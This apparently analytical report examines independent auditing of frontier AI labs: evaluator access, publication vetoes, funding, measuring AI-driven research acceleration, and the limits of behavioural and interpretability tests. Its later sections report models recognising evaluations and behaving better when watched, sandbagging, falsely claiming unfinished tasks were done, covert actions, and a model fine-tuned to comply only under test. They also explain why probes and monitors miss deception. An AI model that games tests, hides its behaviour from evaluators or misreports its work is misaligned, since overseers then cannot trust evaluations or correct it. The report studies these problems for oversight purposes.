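The EU has the strongest legal powers. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described the EU's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access, including to source code. These powers let it investigate a company that refuses to cooperate, but they don't require every developer to hire an auditor regularly.

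Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and its AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol in a public register. A register would make it easier to see who audits whom, but enrolment alone wouldn't show that an auditor was competent or independent. At least one large developer, Google, has also called for government-overseen audits of frontier models.

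### Who decides what the public learns

A developer can limit an evaluation by choosing the evaluator, the questions or the people available for interview. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own criteria and be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI falls far short of this. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter an employee from reporting damaging information about a manager.

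Control over publication matters as much as access. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing and to treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has let METR, Apollo and others publish reports. But it can still refuse to approve a damaging report, and readers may never know that the report existed.

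METR negotiated better terms at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, still needs approval to publish.

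In November, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a project that began before the embedded programme. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, then redacted a large part of the report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

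McCandlish's second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster progress could increase the risk METR was studying. But if the recipe stays private, the public has to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR has no product to sell, though nobody outside can repeat the reading. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator with the same access could also check the conclusions.

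Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings. A delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but for findings about management or company culture, it mostly protects the company's reputation. Any rule that allows a delay should therefore set a deadline.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

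Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

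Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the firings were frightening their former colleagues. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said some feared searches of their personal phones.

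OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information, and it denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not explain how. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it remained committed to outside evaluation.

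Both accounts suggest contact with outside evaluators played some part in the dismissals. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the company's real motive, and neither has published evidence that would settle it. Korbak feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. That did not happen, and METR was among the four evaluators in November, although it had less access than it wanted.

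The effect on other employees may last longer. A company has to protect trade secrets, but staff who are unsure what counts as secret will tend to say too little. OpenAI could reduce their fear of saying too much with written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, and with interviews that managers neither attend nor learn about. In October, METR proposed private staff interviews.

### Who pays

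OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. The rule removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but assessors still have an interest in being hired again, and frontier AI has only a handful of potential clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to detect accounting fraud, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

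Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is a harder case. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, regardless of the quality of Faculty's work.

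METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for partnerships such as the Hugging Face inquiry. Its money comes mainly from philanthropists, with some from AISI and a contract with the EU's AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026, it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies, and donors can't provide access to a model that its developer hasn't released.

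Donations on this scale can support METR, but they may not support an industry of auditors. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year. METR's $71 million would cover about four months of either company's planned spending at the $200 million rate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

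One answer is to pool the money. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund checks on the quality of audits. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after the Enron scandal. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund that board, so no company can punish it by withholding payment. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A fuller version for AI would also pool the audit fees and have an independent body assign the auditors.

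Assigned auditors would have less reason to please the developer, but developers would object to opening their most valuable secrets to people they hadn't chosen. A company could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a bad report, and if only some companies joined, the more responsible ones would bear a cost that the others avoided. A compulsory levy would solve both funding problems, but it requires legislation.

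Governments could instead pay for the audits or carry them out. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could recruit enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they worry about concentrating oversight in one institution. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. AISI shows that a government can build expertise, but despite its secure funding, it was not included in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. Publicly funded auditors would also need a legal right of access.

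## Can the pace of AI development be measured from outside the companies?

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research, better models will arrive sooner and may speed up research further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, therefore includes a threshold for such acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

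On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company said it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's future research. Outsiders can't check either statement without the company's data.

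Proposals to slow AI development run into the same difficulty, because a regulator who wants to halve the pace has to know what it is. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

### Shares of code and research

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google has put the AI-written share of its new code at 50 percent.

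The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 80 lines and she writes 20, AI's share is 80 percent but the total hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and AI adds 400, AI's share is also 80 percent but the total is five times as large.

Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, instead tries to infer the effect on research from Anthropic's total code output. This requires an assumption about bottlenecks. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could at most double their useful output. If the amount of code far more than doubled, the extra code would have to be less useful. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

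In September, Anthropic published a measure closer to research itself, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. An outsider would want to know whether the same model, with the same instructions, rated both months, since a change in either could alter the result even if the work stayed the same. Independent reviewers could rate a sample of the work and publish how often they agreed with the model.

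### From personal productivity to overall progress

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive AI made them. For Claude Mythos Preview, the average answer was about fourfold, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The company's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. By October, users of the most capable internal model were reporting a gain of about 12-fold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

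Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at only about 1.55-fold. It defines the gain more strictly, as how much faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. Staff may instead be reporting the speedup on individual tasks. If a chart takes four hours by hand and one hour with AI, an employee may report a fourfold gain, even though nobody would have made the chart without AI.

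Redwood's figure is an outsider's low-confidence guess, so it does not refute the survey. But there are other reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in its own research that people struggle to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

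Even an accurate productivity figure would have to be converted into a pace of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Redwood assumes that better methods account for two thirds of progress and larger runs for one third. If AI makes staff L times as fast and nothing else changes, then:

*Pace of progress compared with no AI help = 2/3 × L^a + 1/3*

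The exponent a describes how heavily research depends on labour as opposed to compute. Redwood's best guess is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Speed-up of staff | Pace if a = 0.3 | Pace if a = 0.55 | Pace if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Redwood's estimate) | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 4× (staff survey, Mythos Preview) | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.1× |
| 12× (staff polls, October) | 1.7× | 2.9× | 4.1× |

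A true fourfold speed-up could therefore leave Anthropic well below its threshold or slightly above it, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured well. With the exponent's middle value, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast for progress to double. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. The formula gives that answer only if the exponent is about 0.25, which is below Redwood's range. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its model or let a third party review it. That seems reasonable, since the company used the estimate to argue that it had not crossed the threshold.

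### An outside scale with private data

Test scores can be used to measure progress without asking staff. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks link the company's private results to public ones, so AECI scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

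Anthropic then measured acceleration in three steps:

1. It plotted the AECI scores of its own models over time, keeping only those that set a new record.
2. It chose a breakpoint and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones.
3. It divided the later slope by the earlier one.

A ratio of 2 means that scores were rising twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the higher ratio depends on very few data points. Also, few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely.

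The scale originated outside the company, but an outsider could repeat only part of the measurement.

| Part of the measurement | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Statistical method | Yes, Epoch AI's version is public |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Yes, for models that Anthropic lets outsiders use |
| Scores on private benchmarks | No |
| Choice of breakpoint | Yes, given the AECI scores |
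| Scores of unreleased models | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Cause of any acceleration | Not from test scores |

Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The company re-ran the analysis without some groups of benchmarks and found the ratio relatively stable, but outsiders cannot verify this. Anthropic could let an evaluator choose the benchmarks, or publish scores with the names of sensitive benchmarks removed.

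Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the main advances, who said AI had helped them little. The company acknowledged that it could not support this publicly because the details were sensitive, but it told external reviewers more. It also found that early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries were exaggerated.

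Anthropic also made a weaker argument, that because earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview, any past acceleration would not show what Mythos Preview itself could contribute. Redwood replied that if less capable models had already caused a large acceleration, a more capable model should cause an even larger one.

Anthropic regards its index mainly as a way to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. But the trend could stay steady even if AI is making research faster, because something else could be slowing it down, such as ideas becoming harder to find.

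### What the public index would miss

Epoch AI has claimed, based on simulated data, that its public index would reveal a doubled pace within two to three months. Real data are harder to interpret because one unusually strong model can rise further above the trend than three months of doubled progress would. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, or 3.4 points every three months, so doubling that pace would put them 3.4 points above the trend after three months. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, but Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic announced nine days later, was only about 1 point above it. Only later models will show whether the pace has changed.

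The most capable models may also be unreleased. METR examined such models during its eleven weeks at Anthropic and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had completed training runs for three of them between July and October. The assessment found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included the unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, a reader could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

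The analyst's choices also affect the result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Another is that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks. METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It added that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that models may be improving faster on these than at research.

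METR combined this evidence with its interviews and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier pace. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how the policy is read. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had asked whether AI alone doubled the pace. Cotra reads the July version as requiring that overall progress double and that AI be a plausible cause, and she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

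A doubling threshold is hard to apply when the measurement is this uncertain. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had published its estimate with a range, readers could have seen how close the company was to its own threshold.

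### Other signs of automated research

A single ratio also doesn't measure whether people can still supervise the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics of automation and its effects. Outsiders could verify some of these metrics much more easily than others.

| Who could verify the metric | Metrics |
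|---|---|
| Researchers using public sources, at least roughly | Number of AI researchers; division of compute between activities; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
| Independent evaluators with access to the models | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Auditors inside the company | How researchers spend their time; compute as a share of research spending; AI errors that escape review; attempts by AI to subvert research; actions that AI may take without approval; whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage |
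| Nobody, except by asking staff | Productivity gains; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |

The public metrics are only loosely connected to automation. A falling number of researchers might mean that AI has replaced some of them, but a fast-growing company could automate much of its research and still hire more people. Outside estimates of how a company divides its compute are also rough, for the same reasons as estimates of training compute.

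Compute as a share of research spending should be easier to check than most internal metrics, because financial auditors already examine a company's accounts. If a company spends $8 billion on research computing and $2 billion on researchers, the share is 80 percent. As AI does more of the work, the share should rise. But it would also rise, to 89 percent, if higher chip prices doubled the company's computing bill. Auditors would need to separate changes in price from changes in how the company does its research.

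Independent evaluators can measure performance on research tasks more directly, but their tests may become too easy. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made a piece of code run 399 times as fast, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold improvement as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic once used a set of such tests to rule out dangerous research ability, but its recent models score too well for the set to do so. The tests also provide little evidence of whether a model can choose research questions or coordinate a long project, which may be the work that still limits progress.

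Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together. For instance, if AI had a growing role in important decisions and more of its errors were escaping review, people might be losing control of AI research even if its pace had not changed. Companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. This would protect trade secrets, though auditors would have to confirm that companies counted the same things in the same way.

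### Four ways to limit the pace

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes four policies for slowing it. They limit different quantities, so a regulator would need different evidence for each.

| Policy | Example | What inspectors would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute goes to serving outside customers | That no frontier training takes place | Companies can prepare training data for later, and people can still find ways to run models more efficiently |
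| Compute shares | At least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How much compute each activity uses | A customer could secretly do a developer's research |
| Limit on models used for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | The model's age, and whether anyone uses a newer one | Inspectors must decide what counts as AI research |
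| Risk ceiling | Less than 1 percent existential risk per month | Forecasts by independent assessors | The forecasts depend on judgement |

Under the AI Futures Project's proposed rule on compute shares, companies would publish the results of their safety research and most of the code, so a company that secretly improved its models under the label of safety would have to share the improvement with competitors. Companies also could not buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, since either could turn compute counted as outside use into research compute. Auditors with access similar to an employee's would inspect the records. The group thinks whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

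The AI Futures Project argues that the first three policies are attractive because inspectors can verify numbers, but that the numbers are imperfect proxies for risk. For example, if 70 percent of compute is reserved for customers and 25 percent for safety, a company with a million chips has 50,000 left for making its models more capable. If it triples its chips, that number rises to 150,000, though the share is still 5 percent. Better algorithms would also let it do more with the same chips. The group therefore wants regulators to adjust the shares using measurements of capability, possibly an index like Epoch AI's. Those measurements would have to cover unreleased models, and developers would have a reason to make their models underperform.

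A risk ceiling is closer to what regulators care about. Unlike a compute share, it would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design. But the group acknowledges that companies would press assessors for favourable forecasts, and that a government could use the subjective process to punish a company it disliked.

Two of the policies fit the idea that quantities closer to risk are harder to verify, but the other two fit it less well. A pause is relatively easy to verify, mainly because it bans all frontier training, so inspectors don't have to decide how much is too much. While it lasts, it also directly stops the development of more dangerous models. Allowing even a little research would make verification harder without tying the rule more closely to risk.

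Under the age limit, a model's age would be easy to check. If a developer published a hash of each finished model, an inspector could confirm nine months later that the model was old enough. Confirming that researchers used no newer model would be harder, because it would require continuous access to the company's systems. But the rule is closely tied to the risk of a feedback loop, because it delays the use of each new model in building the next. It also becomes stricter as progress speeds up, without the regulator having to measure the pace. At 13.6 points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest one, and at twice that pace, about 20.

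## Which properties that matter for risk have no physical measure?

Regulators care about a model's age or training compute only as a clue to the harm the model might cause. That harm also depends on what the model would do when nobody is testing it, which no instrument measures. The table lists four groups of properties that matter for risk, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Kind of property | Examples | How people learn about it | What could show that a figure is wrong |
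|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | Number of chips, electricity use | Counting or measuring | A second instrument |
| Behaviour under test | Test scores, share of harmful requests refused | Running the test | Another run of the test |
| Disposition outside the test | Honesty, aims | Inference from behaviour or from the model's internals | Misbehaviour in real use, if someone notices it |
| Probability of future harm | Chance of a catastrophe this year | Judgement | Hardly anything, if the event is rare |

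Arms control has mostly relied on properties that can be physically measured. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War treaty distinguished the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked identical from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure with a detector. A treaty could ban AI models that would deceive their operators, but inspectors would have no such detector, because nobody knows of a physical signature that all such models share.

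### From behaviour to disposition

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model may be disposed to deceive even if the occasion never arises.

Capabilities are easier to establish. A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what evaluators must assume before they treat a failed test as a sign of safety. They must assume that they have thought of every way the model could cause harm, chosen test tasks the model would have to master before it could cause that harm, and gotten the model to show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, but they see no way yet to justify them for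 harm a model might cause on its own.

Tests of honesty or aims face a further problem, because a model may behave well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this worry into a formal argument, which rests on four premises:

1. A test covers a finite number of situations.
2. A disposition also covers the situations that the test leaves out.
3. Tests may differ from real use in ways the model can detect, and its behaviour may depend on the difference.
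4. The evaluator sees only how the model behaves in the test.

Suppose one model is honest everywhere, while another is honest whenever it recognises a test and dishonest the rest of the time. If the second model recognises every test, the two produce the same results, and the evaluator cannot tell which one is on the bench. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

*Odds that the model is honest after a pass = odds before × (chance that an honest model passes / chance that the other model passes)*

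If both models are certain to pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training methods to fine-tune a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to show that such a model can exist. It complied perfectly when the prompt made clear that it was being evaluated, and less reliably when the prompt only implied it. The experiment doesn't show that any commercial model works this way.

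The argument is weaker if the model sometimes fails to recognise a test. A model that misses 5 percent of tests and misbehaves in each of those would pass 100 independent tests only 0.6 percent of the time, so passing all 100 would multiply the odds that a model is honest by about 170. Evaluators therefore gain a lot by making tests resemble ordinary use. But this calculation assumes a model that misbehaves at every opportunity. One that would misbehave only in a rare situation could pass every test without recognising any of them, because the situation never came up.

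*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which draws on Aristotle's account of character, proposes disturbing a model and then removing the disturbance. A model with a stable disposition should return to appropriate behaviour by itself. This could distinguish a settled habit from a response to the latest prompt, but a model that recognised the test could change its behaviour to pass.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

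The third premise is partly empirical, and researchers have gathered considerable evidence for it. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, signs of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Apollo Research found a similar increase between released models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the written reasoning in 22.1 percent of Apollo's samples showed clear signs of evaluation awareness, compared with 17.3 percent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 percent for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

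Apollo also tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by putting it in situations where a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5 had underperformed in tests of this kind in 2025, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5.5 answered 99.6 percent of the questions correctly in the main test, and it was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this type. But 52 percent of the samples showed signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none when Apollo removed the incentive to score badly.

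OpenAI describes the result as reassuring but a reason for caution. Only 0.4 percent of the answers were wrong. Even if all the errors came from the 48 percent of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would have answered more than 99 percent of those correctly, assuming each sample counts equally. Visible awareness therefore can't explain the good score, though awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning still could. GPT-5.5 behaved less well in another test, where it falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4.

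The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3, reported in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The researchers counted covert actions, in which the model hid or misrepresented something its users or developers would want to know. Removing the model's reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A test of o3 that ignored this effect could have understated its covert actions by almost half. But o3 still misbehaved fairly often when it did mention a test, unlike the perfect performer in the formal argument.

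Evaluation awareness has already affected what evaluators are willing to conclude. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page says Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov says the model's strong evaluation awareness was one of the reasons. In Meta's Muse Spark, Apollo later found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed up to then.

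A low rate is hard to interpret too. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, quoted by Forkast, Apollo warned that a fall in visible awareness could mean that the model is less aware or that its awareness "is less visible to evaluators". Similarly, METR says it might become more worried if bad behaviour fell sharply in future OpenAI models, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

If both good and bad results can be grounds for concern, judging the risk requires other evidence too, and evidence about training can help. A developer that penalises a model for suspicious reasoning may teach it to stop writing such reasoning down. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training, and an auditor with access to the training records could check this.

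### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the tests but not in normal driving, when they emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public in 2015. The laboratory instruments had worked correctly, and repeating the official test would have given the same misleading result.

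Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the deception by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They could do this because the regulator cared about nitrogen oxides, which are the same physical substances on the road as in the laboratory, so outsiders could measure them wherever the car went.

The nearest equivalent for AI is monitoring real use, which gets around the second premise by covering some of the situations that tests leave out. This is harder than measuring exhaust because a car emits gas whenever its engine runs, whereas a model might deceive someone only rarely. Whoever does the monitoring also has to judge whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. And most records of real use belong to developers and their customers, so outsiders can't easily monitor a model the way they can test a car on the road.

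The cases also differ in their causes. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, and investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. During training, a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and no single line of code contains that behaviour.

### What a model's internals can show

One reply to the argument is that evaluators could examine a model's internal workings, which are physical, instead of relying on its behaviour. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which the chips hold in memory. Anyone with the model's weights and the same text can recompute them, with small rounding differences. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent.

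A common tool is a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies. The probe then scores new activations by how closely they resemble each group. Apollo Research describes how Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that puts activations into words. Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, but awareness in the model's written reasoning in only 0.8 percent. Using the natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that also puts activations into words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16 percent of the time.

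Anthropic also found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common when it suppressed the internal patterns it associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This is better evidence than a probe score, because changing the patterns changed what the models did. But it doesn't prove that the patterns represent only "this is a test". If they also make a model generally cautious, suppressing them would worsen behaviour for a different reason.

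To calibrate a deception detector that uses a model's activations, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, just as calibrating a thermometer requires known temperatures, such as the freezing and boiling points of water.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and describe three difficulties in labelling it.

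Misleading behaviour may be a learned habit or a deliberate strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The summaries misled the system that checked them, but the model may have learned a habit without planning to conceal anything.

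Researchers often produce examples of deception by placing a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to deceive, so the model may only be role-playing.

A prompt can change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts an answer it gave in another conversation is not necessarily lying.

Researchers can try to avoid these problems by looking for false statements instead of deceptive intent, training a model to deceive on purpose, or taking labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider all three useful but insufficient. Written reasoning is a reasonably good source of labels today, but detectors matter most for models that no longer write down their intentions, and a probe calibrated on stated intentions has not been tested on hidden ones.

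Probe readings of evaluation awareness are somewhat better supported, because researchers know which of their prompts describe tests. But a probe might respond to something else those prompts share.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with high headline accuracy can be much less useful in practice. The researchers took records of tasks carried out by Google's Gemini, ran them through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and looked for signs of falsification in that model's activations. The probe scored a record with falsification higher than one without it 97.9 percent of the time. But when it was set to raise false alarms on 2 percent of harmless turns, it caught only 56.8 percent of the records with falsification, and at 1 percent it caught 18.9 percent.

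Suppose an ordinary task takes 20 turns and one task in 1,000 involves falsification. If false alarms occurred independently on 2 percent of turns, about a third of honest tasks would trigger at least one. Reviewers would face almost 600 flagged honest tasks for each real case they caught.

The method is useful for closed models because it needs only a record of what the model did. This also means it measures how GLM represents Gemini's actions, not Gemini's own internal states, so it would miss any intention of Gemini's that left no trace in the record.

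Fujimoto and Benz conclude that interpretability cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. That seems right for evidence used in a treaty or a licence. Interpretability readings are still useful for deciding when to investigate further, especially when they contradict what a model writes.

### Multiplying a physical quantity by a judged one

Risk metrics can also combine physical and judged quantities. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes one modelled on banking regulation, where banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. It estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

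*Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1. An autonomy of 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far, and a reach of 1 matches the most widely deployed. Mehta uses effective compute, which includes an estimate of gains from better methods. The metric is most likely to be objective if it uses plain training compute instead.

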